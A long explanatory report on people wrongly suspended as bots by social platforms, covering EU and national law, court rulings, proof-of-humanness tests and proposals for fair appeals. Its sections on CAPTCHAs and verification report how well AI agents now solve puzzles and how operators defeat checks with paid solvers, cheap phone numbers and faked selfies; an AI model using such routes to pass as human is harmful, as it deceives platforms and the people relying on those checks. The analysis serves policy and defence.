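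This certified body doesn't take disputes about impersonation, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. A European with a problem like that of Athenia Rodney, Talon Doak or the Indiana lawyer Mark Zuckerberg would have to look for another one, as would anyone suspended by X.

For some people, 65 days is also far too long. The No Kings suspension turned out to be a bot case. *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte* (Ballweber, 2026) reports Meta's explanation that its AI suspected a bot because activity on the Instagram account was unusually high. The activity was high because the movement was holding nationwide protests that day. Meta restored the account within hours and apologised, but a protest movement needs its account most on the day of the protest, and no outside body could have acted in time.

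### The right not to be judged by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal effects or affects them "similarly significantly". A company can still automate a decision that it needs for a contract with the person, but it must then let them obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Other articles entitle people to a copy of their data and to meaningful information about how such decisions are made.

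The most useful ruling is about hidden restrictions on a politician's page, not about a bot flag. Meta had cited hate speech, support for dangerous people and organisations, and bullying when it cut the reach of a Belgian politician's Facebook posts in 2021 without telling him, a practice known as shadowbanning. As Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, explains, the Court of Appeal in Ghent ruled against Meta on 3 June 2024. Its reasoning went step by step:

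1. Meta could not show that a person had taken part, except in one of the sanctions.
2. Deleting posts and adding warnings did not affect the politician significantly enough for Article 22, but the shadowban did, because a politician depends on reaching people.
3. Meta could in principle rely on the contract exception, since it has to enforce its rules to keep users safe.
4. The exception failed here because no person was involved in the shadowban and the politician had no way to contest it.

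The court awarded him damages for the extra advertising he had bought in 2021 and for harm to his reputation. He also claimed that the shadowban had continued after 2021, but his only evidence was figures showing that his reach was still low. Meta gave other explanations for that, which the court accepted.

Losing an account is surely worse than losing some reach, so a bot suspension should be able to meet the same test. But the court based its finding on the man's job and stressed that the ruling doesn't automatically extend to other cases. A business like the Hansons' would have a good argument that a suspension affects it significantly, but its owners would have to claim as individuals because the GDPR protects only people. The owner of a private account full of saved videos would have a much weaker argument.

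A platform can also avoid Article 22 by having an employee take a real part in the decision, which would be an improvement for most flagged people. Article 22 is of limited use to students because a teacher or panel normally decides whether a flagged essay is cheating, however heavily they rely on the detector's score. The Digital Services Act doesn't help students either, since a university that marks an essay isn't acting as a host.

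People who work through an app have stronger protection on paper. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and can demand a review, which the company has two weeks to answer. If the decision was wrong, the company must correct it or pay compensation. A courier whose account a delivery app mistakes for a fake would have clearer rights than a shopkeeper who finds customers on Instagram. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so hardly anyone can have tested them yet.

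### What courts have ordered

Some courts have ordered platforms to restore accounts. None of the following cases involved a reported bot flag, but the judges mostly objected that users weren't given reasons or a hearing, which would matter just as much to someone accused of being a bot.

In Paris, a historian lost her Facebook account after publishing an article that denounced the crimes of Daesh (Islamic State) in Africa. Meta sent a generic email that listed several kinds of forbidden post, including hate speech and support for violent groups. *Meta breached contract by closing Facebook account of historian* (Blocman, 2024) reports that the court found the article matched nothing on the list and ruled on 5 June 2024 that Meta had broken its contract. The court awarded her €7,000, including €4,000 for advertising she had paid for, €1,000 for her lost work and €2,000 for losing a means of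 communication. It rejected her claim that Meta had infringed her freedom of expression, because she could publish elsewhere.

A Greek court ordered Meta to restore lawyer Ariadne Nouka's accounts while her case continued. According to Protothema's *Greek court orders Meta to reactivate user’s Facebook and Instagram accounts*, Meta had closed them minutes after she took down a video of herself discussing loans on television. She says Meta gave no clear reason and rejected her objection without explanation. She calls the closure censorship, but the temporary order didn't settle that question.

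German courts have gone furthest, partly by treating Meta as a dominant company that must not abuse its position. In 2021, Meta blocked the Facebook account of Filmwerkstatt Düsseldorf, a film association. Heuking's *Meta blocks Facebook account of an association* (2025) reports that the appeal court in Düsseldorf decided Meta may not block accounts without first hearing the user and giving an objective reason. The judgment, OLG Düsseldorf (2025), is dated 2 April 2025, about four years after the block. CAIDP's *National Court Decision on Facebook*, apparently on the same dispute, adds that Meta's failure to explain the block in detail counted heavily against it.

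A Berlin court took a similar view that July but allowed exceptions for urgent cases, according to LHR's *Instagram account blocked*. LHR is a law firm that represents suspended users, so it has an interest in making such cases look winnable. The exception could matter a lot for bot flags, because a platform will normally say it has to stop a spam attack at once.

The Munich appeal court relied on contract law instead. According to the headnotes to OLG München's *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026), terms that let a social network remove posts or block users are void unless they include a binding procedure for hearing the user. A network that permanently closes an account must also prove that it had a serious reason. This ruling would help someone accused of being a bot more than any other here, because the platform would have to prove its accusation,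 and it is very hard for a person to prove that they are not a bot. To win, the platform would have to show the judge some of the signals it normally keeps secret.

Meta's terms send disputes to Irish courts, but judges in Düsseldorf found that clause invalid. In July 2026 the Frankfurt appeal court went further and ordered Meta to stop blocking the Instagram account of an influencer who lives in Cyprus. *Meta must unblock influencer's Instagram account*, by LHR, the firm that represented the influencer, reports that the judges looked at where the block took effect, not where the influencer lived. The firm says Meta had given no reasons for the block.

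### Outside the EU

American law mostly protects the platform. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Judges have generally counted removing a user as part of publishing, so most lawsuits over suspensions fail early. The Supreme Court has also treated a platform's choices about what to show as speech protected by the First Amendment. No federal law requires platforms to give suspended users a reason or an appeal.

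A claim for breach of contract sometimes survives if the company broke a specific promise. But platforms write their own terms, which usually allow them to suspend accounts on suspicion. Meta's American terms also limit its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid it in the past year. Mark Zuckerberg, an Indiana lawyer who shares his name with Meta's chief executive, has a stronger claim than most because he can argue that Meta kept his advertising money without delivering the advertisements.

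Some Americans have tried small claims courts, where people can sue for modest sums without a lawyer. Engadget reported in 2024 that several had got their accounts back this way, in some cases because Meta's lawyers contacted them before the hearing. They may have succeeded because their cases reached an employee, much as Dunnagan's did when his post spread. A company can afford to settle a few such claims but might fight them if thousands of people sued.

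The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. A 2025 reform lets companies automate more decisions, as long as people can still obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Online Safety Act requires services to accept complaints from users they ban over supposedly illegal content, but this right is poorly suited to people accused of being bots. Ofcom, the regulator, doesn't rule on individual complaints, and the UK has no equivalent of the Article 21 bodies.

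In India, large social networks must have a grievance officer in the country who answers complaints by a fixed deadline. A user who loses can appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, which the government appoints, and the platform must obey its orders. Digital rights groups dislike this arrangement because it gives ministers influence over what stays online. For a wrongly flagged user with no interest in politics, it may still be better than a default decision that the platform can ignore.

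### What one person could do

If a platform suspended Lena as a bot, she could try these steps in order:

| Place | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Appeal to the platform and request her data; urgent court order; certified dispute body; regulator; ordinary lawsuit | Free except for court, where losing could cost thousands of euros |
| United Kingdom | Appeal and request her data; demand human review; data protection regulator; small claim | Free until the claim, then from about £35 in England |
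| United States | Appeal; state attorney general; small claim | Free until the claim, then about $30 to $75 in California |
| India | Grievance officer; Grievance Appellate Committee within 30 days; court | Free until court |

A wrongly flagged person should first save the notice and download their data, since they may not be able to later. In Europe and Britain, the platform normally has a month to answer a request for personal data. The answer might include the logins or linked accounts that led to the flag, although companies can withhold details that would expose their security systems.

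In Germany, a locked-out user who waits too long can lose the chance to get an urgent court order. In *Ihr, die ihr eintretet, lasst alle Hoffnung fahren* (2025), a blogger whom Facebook had locked out over a screenshot from The New York Times says his lawyers told him he had to apply within four weeks of learning of the block. He had missed that deadline by about a month, but could still file an ordinary lawsuit. The limit varies somewhat between German courts, but it is always short.

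Lena would therefore have to hire a lawyer before she knew whether the free steps would work. Her platform might take months to answer her appeal, and Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. If she earned her living from the account, she would probably do best to appeal on the first day, give the platform a week or two to reply, and then see a lawyer. In Germany the loser pays the winner's legal costs, so a strong case might cost her little. If she used the account only now and then, she would more likely stick to the free steps and wait.

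## Can a person prove that they are human?

While Lena waits for an answer to her appeal, her platform may let her back in sooner if she takes a test that only a person is supposed to be able to pass. Such a test might show that a person was present, who that person is, or that they have no other account on the site. It can't show that a person runs the account from day to day, because the test takes only a minute or two and the person can hand the account to software afterwards.

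Researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts with invented AI characters to post 1,783 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum, over about four months. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that these accounts would have passed the check Reddit has since introduced, because a researcher controlled each one.

Whether passing a test of being human clears someone depends on the accusation. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, wants to know whether "there [is] actually a human using Reddit right now", whatever tools they use, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*. Lena would therefore clear herself on Reddit by showing that she is human. X objects to the automation itself, so she could pass every test there and still be suspended for her scheduled posts.

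| Test | What a pass shows | What it reveals | Who may be unable to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle | Browser details | Many blind, deaf and dyslexic people |
| Text-message code | Access to a phone number | The number | People who have lost or share a number |
| Identity document | Possession of a document, or a good image of one | Name, birth date, often address | People without papers, or whose papers show an old name |
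| Live selfie | A face that moves on request | The face | People whose faces the software misreads |
| Device check or passkey | Possession of a suitable device | Very little | People with old or modified phones, or only a shared computer |
| Iris scan | An iris that is new to the database | A code made from the iris | People far from a scanner or with some eye conditions |
| Personhood credential | An issuer has accepted the holder as a real person | Nothing else, if it works as designed | Anyone whom no issuer will enrol |

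### Puzzles that software can solve

Google's reCAPTCHA, the most common CAPTCHA, scores visitors before it tests them. Someone signed in to a Google account with a long history may only have to tick a box, while an unknown or suspicious visitor gets picture puzzles. People whom Google has just locked out of their accounts can therefore get the puzzles, because they can no longer use the account history that would have spared them. Belshaw's *Anonymous credentials for the web (no, not those kind)* quotes a complaint from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that people who use VPNs or private windows run into "endless CAPTCHAs".

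AI got much better at these puzzles between 2025 and 2026. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) found that people solved 93.3% of a set of modern puzzles and that every AI agent it tested did far worse. By December, an agent in *AgentBay* (2025) failed only 36% of its attempts. In *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), the best of eight agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, passed 90% of the basic puzzles and 62% of harder ones. In September 2026, *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) reported that an automated solver passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. The puzzles differed from study to study, so the figures don't form a single trend, but the gap between people and software has clearly narrowed a lot.

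Passing is evidence that someone is human only if people pass more often than bots:

odds of a person after a pass = odds before × P(pass | person) ÷ P(pass | bot)

Suppose the invented service whose detector flagged ten bots for every person sends everyone it flags to a CAPTCHA. If 93.3% of people and 92.6% of bots pass, those who pass will still include about one person for every ten bots. Failing is also weak evidence that an account is a bot, since 6.7% of people and 7.4% of bots fail. Suspending those who fail would therefore lock out people and bots at almost the same rate.

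One response is to invent new puzzles. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, found that leading models solved some existing types 80% to 100% of the time, so they designed 27 new types, with tasks such as judging depth, following motion and dragging pieces into place. People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles, in about half a minute each, while the best AI model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. At those rates, about 63% of the accounts that passed on the invented service would belong to people. With three independent tries, bots would pass about 17% of the time, and the share belonging to people would drop to 37%.

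The gap between people and AI is partly due to how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a type of puzzle only if Google's Gemini 3 Flash failed it more than 70% of the time in a trial and people nearly always passed. Several other models also failed the chosen puzzles, so the gap was real, but more capable models have come out since.

Liu and colleagues also argue that attacks would cost too much, citing a bill of about $3,122 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash, however, solved 3.2% of the puzzles for $6.50. That is about $1.50 per solved puzzle, even if the $6.50 covered only the smaller of their two test sets, which has 135 puzzles.

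Bot operators can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that workers will solve one for a fraction of a cent. New puzzles don't prevent this, because they have to be easy for people. The worker who solves the puzzle is human but has no connection to the account.

A site can also check how the visitor solves the puzzle, for instance whether the clicks and drags look natural. When Song and colleagues added such checks, Claude Opus 4.6's score on those puzzles fell from 88% to 24%, and the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. Passing these checks is stronger evidence that a visitor is human than a correct answer alone, at least until agents learn to imitate the movements. But the checks may wrongly fail more people who have a tremor, or who use a keyboard or eye-tracker instead of a mouse, because they also move unusually.

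### Phone numbers, documents and faces

A text-message code shows that whoever typed it can read messages sent to a particular phone number. According to Novaknown, on 15 October 2026 a number that would pass TikTok's sign-up check cost less than a cent, and one for X cost 31 cents. An honest person who has lost their number may find this check harder to pass than a bot operator does.

A code is more useful when it goes to a phone number that the owner registered before the problem arose. Google is expanding this kind of check for suspended users, Sharma reports. A correct code suggests that the original owner has returned, so it is fairly good evidence against hijacking. It is weak evidence against automation, because a bot's operator can also register a number and keep it.

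In a document check, the user normally photographs a passport or driving licence, and often their own face. Reddit already uses one in the UK, though to check age and not to find bots. British users must send an identity document or a selfie to an outside company, Persona, according to FIDO Alliance's *Reddit implements mandatory ID verification for UK users under Online Safety Act*.

Document checks make people reveal far more than a suspicion of automation justifies, and they are not very secure. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can make a realistic selfie of someone holding a licence, and that criminals buy photographs of real people with their passports. A passport's chip is harder to fake because the issuing state digitally signs its data, but it helps only if the user has a passport and the site can read the chip.

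Live selfie checks ask the user to turn their head or follow on-screen instructions, to rule out a photograph or a recording. Adler and colleagues point out that AI video can increasingly follow such instructions too, although US guidance on identity checks still recommended these checks at the time. The platform also needs an existing picture of the owner to compare with the selfie. If the owner never posted one, as with Justin Diego's anonymous X account, the platform can see a face but cannot tell whether it is the owner's.

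### Passkeys and device checks

In device attestation, a chip inside a phone or computer signs a statement that the device is genuine and runs approved software, and the site checks the signature. This hinders someone who runs thousands of imitation phones on one server, but not someone who uses many real phones. Manufacturers choose which software is approved, so a person who has installed a different operating system for privacy may fail the check.

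A passkey is a secret key that a device uses only after someone unlocks it with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. The site receives a signature, not the face, fingerprint or PIN. This is probably the best of the common checks for someone in Diego's position because it reveals so little.

A passkey also proves little. Face ID, Apple's face-recognition lock, accepts any face the phone's owner has enrolled, and one person can own several phones. Adler and colleagues similarly object that phone numbers, email addresses and hardware keys are not scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to two people. Reddit has conceded that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something".

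### Iris scans and false duplicates

A biometric check can go further and test whether somebody has enrolled before. The best-known example is World ID, formerly associated with the name Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. World ID had six million sign-ups by July 2024, according to Adler and colleagues.

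*Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems, describes the iris as a "conclusive biometric marker". It can't be entirely conclusive on a large scale, because each newcomer faces a comparison with everyone who came before. Let r be the chance that two different people's codes match by mistake, and N the number already enrolled. Then

chance of a wrong refusal = 1 − (1 − r)^N ≈ N × r

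when N × r is small. Suppose that r is one in a trillion, which is an invented figure. By the time a billion people had enrolled, the next person would have a one in 1,000 chance of a wrong refusal, and the system would already have turned away about 500,000 people. It would accept that each of them was human and wrongly conclude that they were trying to enrol twice. They would have to show that someone else's eye resembled theirs, without being able to see the other person's record.

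### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, propose a credential that lets its holder show a site that they are a person without revealing anything else. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to link its use on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer work together. The proposal does not require biometrics, and the issuer could be a government, a charity or a company. British Columbia already issues something similar.

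It would work roughly like this:

1. The person enrols. The issuer checks that they are real and have not enrolled before, using an official document, a biometric scan, or people who already have credentials and will vouch for them.
2. The person's device creates a pair of matching keys, one secret and one public. The issuer adds the public key to a list.
3. When a site asks for proof, the device shows that it holds a secret key matching some key on the list, without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
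4. The device also calculates a number from the secret key and the site's name. The same credential always gives the same number on that site and an unrelated number elsewhere.

The number lets a site limit each credential to one account, or to three, without learning whose credential it is. It could also help someone recover an account. If Diego had opened his account with a credential, he could show that he was the same holder without giving his name. Adler and colleagues don't discuss this use, but it follows from the design.

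They want several issuers, so that people who distrust one can go to another. This loosens the limit on accounts, since a site that accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential may end up with five accounts for one person. They consider this a reasonable compromise, because five accounts are far less useful to a spammer than 5,000.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the credential doesn't show that its holder runs the account. Someone could verify a dating profile and then let an AI agent write the messages. If sites set no limits, the researchers expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to bots. So the credential mainly limits how many accounts one person can automate. They also suggest that AI assistants could carry proof that a real person is behind them, which would suit Lena's scheduling tool better than a test that treats all automation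 as suspicious.

### If an issuer refuses, or someone steals the credential

Strong privacy makes a stolen credential harder to replace. An issuer that keeps no record of who holds which credential cannot tell which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest recovery through back-up codes, security questions, a separate hardware key or encrypted records. An issuer could also make credentials expire quickly, so a thief soon loses access and the owner can enrol again. If replacement is too easy, though, people can pretend to have lost theirs and collect several.

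A person refused by one issuer could try another, if there is one that the site accepts. Adler and colleagues call for fallback procedures that don't ask too much of the user, but they don't design any. For example, they don't explain how the person whose iris was falsely matched would contest the result.

A working credential could also make a wrongful suspension worse. At present, someone a platform locks out by mistake can often open another account, even if the rules forbid it. With one credential per person, the platform could recognise them and refuse, which is meant to be one of the scheme's strengths. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that this could hurt well-meaning users who break a rule by accident, and recommend making the rules easy to find and understand, but that wouldn't help someone who broke none. Their design does limit the harm, because a suspension on one site can't carry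 over to another.

### Exclusion and surveillance

Adler and colleagues describe many of the objections to their own proposal. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees in particular may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. A site could use a fake renewal request to trick people into uploading their documents. Even if the cryptography works, people who fear being watched may say less, and sites can still track users through their browsers.

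Many civil liberties groups object to biometric enrolment. Regulators in several countries have investigated Worldcoin, and some have restricted it, though a few later lifted their restrictions. Enrolment also came with a cryptocurrency, which could attract people for reasons other than proving that they are human. Sam Altman co-founded both OpenAI and the company that led Worldcoin's early development. Adler and colleagues disclose that connection and say they endorse no particular system.

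Adler and colleagues' main answer on exclusion is that credentials can be optional and unlock extra features, leaving the basic service open to everyone. But an optional proof can become compulsory in practice. They themselves argue that once trustworthy AI agents can prove who stands behind them, people will suspect agents that don't. People without credentials would probably face the same suspicion. Platforms could start treating a missing credential as another sign of a bot, and the refugee without papers would then be more likely to be flagged and less able to appeal. On the other hand, Adler and colleagues point out that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity they can use online, and an easily obtained credential might help some of them. Which effect would be larger depends on who issues the credentials and how many sites demand them.

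### What platforms adopted in 2026

The clearest example is Reddit's scheme, which Huffman announced on 25 March in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Permitted automated accounts get an "App" label. Accounts that show signs of automation, such as very fast posting, have to verify that a person is there. Huffman wrote that this will be rare and "not sitewide human verification", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*.

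Reddit began with passkeys and Face ID. It next prefers outside biometric services, and it uses government identity checks only where the law requires them. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* quotes a promise that no system will reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or their username and activity to anyone else. Reddit's approach demands much less of users than the passport and selfie that many banned users of other platforms have had to send.

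It is unclear whether Reddit uses World ID. Novaknown lists it among the available methods, but in March Reddit was only considering it, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. X also introduced a humanness test for flagged accounts in October.

Reddit may restrict an account that fails its check, and X has its own test. Neither company appears to have published how many accounts it has tested, how many failed, or how many of those belonged to people. Novaknown says that Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day. If Reddit tested one account for every hundred it removed, it would run 1,000 tests a day. If 2% of the real users tested failed, up to 20 people a day could be locked out.

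## What would a fair process require, and could it work at this scale?

A test of humanness like Reddit's doesn't help people who can't take it, or people a platform accuses of something other than being a bot. They need someone to review their cases properly, and several groups have set out what such a review should involve.

### What the proposals ask for

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) addressed the problem in American government agencies. States had begun using software to cut off people's welfare benefits, and Colorado's program seems to have subjected breast cancer patients to income and asset limits that the law did not allow. Those patients had a constitutional right to notice and a hearing, but a hearing does little to help if nobody can explain what the program did.

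Citron wanted every such system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and the exact rule behind each decision leading to the final one. Officials who hear appeals should also learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer, and explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Studies Citron cites found that both the training and the explanations reduce this bias. For Lena, the invented bicycle repairer, an audit trail would show a reviewer her six posts, the ten-minute gaps, the shared tablet and the rule that combined them.

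The US Constitution doesn't bind private companies, so a platform can ignore all this. In 2018, human rights groups and academics wrote the first Santa Clara Principles for platforms, which covered numbers, notice and appeal. Twelve companies endorsed them, including Apple, Google, Meta, Reddit and Twitter. Under the 2021 revision, the notice should identify the content, the exact rule and how the company detected the violation, and users should be able to read it after they lose the account. Someone who knows the language and had no part in the original decision should review the appeal, along with anything the user adds. Many of the people who complained about Meta and X in 2026 got none of this, so endorsing the principles evidently commits a company to very little.

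Two proposals from 2026 deal specifically with account bans. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and other members of the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, call for a person to review any permanent ban on an "established, human-administered" account before it takes effect. They accept that platforms may have to penalise other accounts in bulk. SMEX (2026), a digital rights group that works in West Asia and North Africa, wants Meta to put all its rules on disabling accounts in one place and allow appeals for every kind of violation.

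| | Citron | Santa Clara Principles | Skeadas and colleagues | SMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | Yes, with possible exceptions for spam | Yes | Yes |
| Specific reasons | Facts and rule behind each step | Content, rule and means of detection | Content and rule | Detailed explanation |
| Warning before loss | Advance notice, with rare exceptions | Not required | Warnings and limited penalties first | Graduated penalties |
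| Chance to submit evidence | At a hearing | Yes | Yes | Not spelled out |
| Human review | By an official who explains any reliance on software | By someone new to the case | Before a permanent ban on an established account | Nobody reviews their own decision |
| Deadline | None | Company tells users its timeline | Yes, but no length given | None |
| Independent review | Courts | "In the long term" | Not covered | Oversight Board |
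| Return of data | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compensation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The proposals mostly agree that users should get notice, reasons and a human reviewer. But they were largely written with posts in mind, and a bot flag may not concern a post. A useful explanation to Lena would describe the behaviour and give the date, such as "repeated posts to several groups on Saturday morning".

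The exception for spam is a more serious gap. The Santa Clara Principles let a company withhold notice from spammers if its rules say so clearly. A real person mistaken for a spammer may then get no notice, as with the similar exception in EU law. A platform could avoid this by showing the reason whenever somebody tries to log in to a flagged account. It would not have to send a billion messages, and spammers who had abandoned their accounts would never see the reason.

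None of the four sets a deadline in days, perhaps because a deadline is hardest to meet when it matters most. Suppose a faulty filter wrongly suspends 500,000 people in a day and a fifth of them appeal. At ten minutes each, those appeals alone would keep 300 reviewers busy for a week. A platform could reasonably promise that if it missed the deadline, it would restore an established account in a limited form until someone had reviewed it.

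Levi Beers lost his Facebook account in January 2026. His case has no reported connection with bots, and the only cause he could think of was an old group he had run in support of kratom, a plant that people take as a drug. In a comment to the Oversight Board, he asked Meta to let banned users export their messages and photos unless there is a lawful reason to refuse. He had no reference number to quote when he asked for help, so he also asked Meta to issue one for every decision, which would cost it almost nothing.

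Compensation would give platforms a financial reason to make fewer mistakes. Paying €10 for each of the 556,764 accounts that Facebook restored in the EU in the first half of 2025 would have cost Meta about €5.6 million. But cash would attract fraudsters, and paying for every reversal would give companies a reason to reverse fewer decisions. Refunding unused advertising money would be more modest, and the company already knows how much it owes.

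### Limiting the damage while the case is open

A platform can reduce the harm of a wrong flag without improving its detector or its appeals. It can suspend only the service where the problem occurred, as Google says it normally does when someone breaks Gemini's rules. Skeadas and colleagues suggest time-outs, or taking away features such as livestreaming and advertising, before any permanent ban.

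Another is to make the first step reversible. The Oversight Board suggested putting an Instagram account into read-only mode for a set period as a penalty for posts that break the rules. The idea suits bot flags even better, because a suspected spam account that can't post, follow or like can't spam, and its owner can still reach their messages and saved posts. Justin Diego, who kept an anonymous X account for bookmarking videos, would have lost very little. Read-only mode is the wrong response to a hijacking, because the thief could still read the owner's messages.

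Deletion should wait until every appeal has ended, with the countdown paused while an appeal is pending. Google's notice gave Noah Dunnagan about eleven months before deletion. In the EU, an appeal followed by an outside review can take longer than that, so a deletion date set on the day of the suspension can pass while the case is still open. Storage should not cost much, since many suspended accounts are nearly empty. Owners who want their data deleted sooner should be able to ask for that.

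The Santa Clara Principles also call for a public notice where removed content used to be. Jasmine Ault of Toronto worried that her friends would think she had blocked them, and a line saying her account was under review would have spared her that worry. The notice shouldn't mention the accusation, particularly when it involves something like child exploitation.

These remedies could lead platforms to suspend more people by mistake. In a letter to MPs, *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, Fernández (2026), a director in X's government affairs team, explains that X decides when software may act alone by weighing the likely number of false positives against how easily a decision can be overturned and how serious it would be to miss a violation. On that reasoning, a platform that makes suspensions easier to undo can accept more mistaken ones. This is fair if everyone gets back in within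 a minute, but not to people who have lost their phone number or can't read the notice, because more of them would be suspended and the remedy doesn't work for them.

### Appeals or audits

The strongest criticism of these proposals is that they focus on the wrong thing. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argued that moderation at this scale will always involve error, so enforcing the rules is a matter of probability. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, went further and called the usual remedy, ever more individual review, "accountability theatre". Appeals correct decisions one at a time, afterwards, but the important choices come earlier, when a company sets its thresholds and decides which errors to accept. Douek wants regulators to examine those choices.

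X's faulty spam filter in March 2026 supports this view. Some users PiunikaWeb quoted had their appeals rejected almost at once, and most people got their accounts back because X found the bug and undid the suspensions in bulk. Citron made a related point in 2008. American courts decide whether someone is entitled to a further procedure partly by weighing its cost against the benefit. Having experts examine a program is too expensive for any single case, but if the flaw affects n people who each lose L on average, it is worth paying a cost C whenever

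n × L > C

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that Douek had set up a false choice. Klonick, who wrote one of the eight works that Douek cites as the standard view, says that none of them describes moderation as crudely as Douek claims. Klonick's stronger argument is that individual decisions are part of the system, so nobody can understand it without them. Klonick also warns that the either-or framing could undo protections that users have only recently won, and objects to a new government agency overseeing the least visible parts of moderation.

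The case of the Indiana lawyer Mark Zuckerberg supports Klonick. Facebook took him for an impostor because of his name, and an audit of average error rates would never have revealed the mistake. But appeals can still leave most errors uncorrected. Suppose a platform suspends 300,000 accounts a day and 1% of them, or 3,000, belong to people who did nothing wrong. If a fifth of these people appeal and reviewers get every case right, 600 get their accounts back and 2,400 stay locked out.

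If an auditor examined 2,000 suspensions chosen at random, they would find about 20 mistakes and could estimate the error rate at between 0.6% and 1.4%. Unlike the appeals, this sample would include people who never complained. But the audit would restore only about 20 accounts, unless those accounts had something in common, such as one mobile network, that the company could search for to correct other mistakes in bulk.

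Audits also depend on appeals being reviewed properly. According to Fernández, X looks for sudden changes in the number of suspensions and successful appeals, and its engineers investigate a filter when they see one. Suppose X normally gets 10,000 appeals a week and reverses 2,000 suspensions, or 20%. A bug then brings 10,000 more appeals, all justified. If reviewers handle them correctly, the reversal rate jumps to 60%. If the software that made the mistake also rejects the new appeals, the rate falls to 10%, which looks like an improvement. The extra appeals might still alert engineers, but only if enough people file them.

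Besides better hearings, Citron proposes requiring agencies to test their software before launch and whenever a policy changes, using invented cases with known answers, written by independent experts. A platform could build a similar test from its own past mistakes, such as suspending a dormant account that activated a gifted trial, a protest group on the day of its protest, or a blind user with a screen reader. A new rule that suspended any of these accounts would not go live.

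Citron also wanted agencies to publish their source code, but accepted that public safety might justify exceptions. Publishing a bot detector's code would be reckless, but an outside auditor could examine the detector in confidence. The difficulty is making sure the company doesn't choose what the auditor sees, as platforms in effect do when they decide which cases to send to Appeals Centre Europe.

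Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, doubts that enough rules and procedures will make the governance of messy human behaviour calculable. That caution applies to audits as much as to appeals, because an error rate for bot flags is only as reliable as the reviewer's judgement of which accounts were bots.

### Would reasons help the spammers?

Fernández told a parliamentary hearing that technical detail about detection could give bad actors "playbooks" (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

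Professional spammers can work out much of what triggers a flag by experimenting. Someone with 1,000 accounts can try a different interval between posts on each group of 100 and see which survive until evening. Lena can't do this because she has only one account. Secrecy therefore slows the spammer down a bit but leaves her unable to tell what she did to get flagged, which is a reason to tell users what kind of behaviour got them flagged and keep the threshold secret.

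The platform can also ask users to explain the behavior that got them flagged. The Oversight Board suggested that users who appeal should be able to pick a label such as "it's satire". For a bot flag, the labels might be "I use a scheduling tool" or "several people share this device". Spammers would pick whichever label worked, so the useful ones are those that the platform can check against its own records. For example, it can check whether the people on Lena's tablet have behaved like three separate volunteers for years.

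### How many reviewers would it take?

The calculation is simple:

reviewers at work each day = suspensions a day × share who appeal × minutes per appeal ÷ 480

where 480 is the number of minutes in an eight-hour day. In April 2026 X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, as Social Media Today reported, or about 300,000 a day. If 5% appeal and each appeal takes ten minutes, that is about 15,000 appeals and 2,500 hours of work a day, enough for some 310 reviewers.

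At the 2024 rate, when X suspended 800 million accounts, handling appeals would take 2,300 reviewers. The payroll would need more than twice that many people, to allow for days off and for shifts with only about six hours of reviewing. At an assumed $20 an hour, this would cost around $24 million a year at the April rate and $180 million at the 2024 rate, or roughly $4.50 per appeal.

| Suspensions | Share who appeal | Minutes each | Reviewers at work each day |
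|---|---|---|---|
| 208 a minute | 5% | 10 | 310 |
| 800 million a year | 5% | 10 | 2,300 |
| 800 million a year | 0.3% | 10 | 140 |
| 800 million a year | 10% | 10 | 4,600 |
| 800 million a year | 5% | 30 | 6,800 |
| 800 million a year | 100% | 10 | 46,000 |

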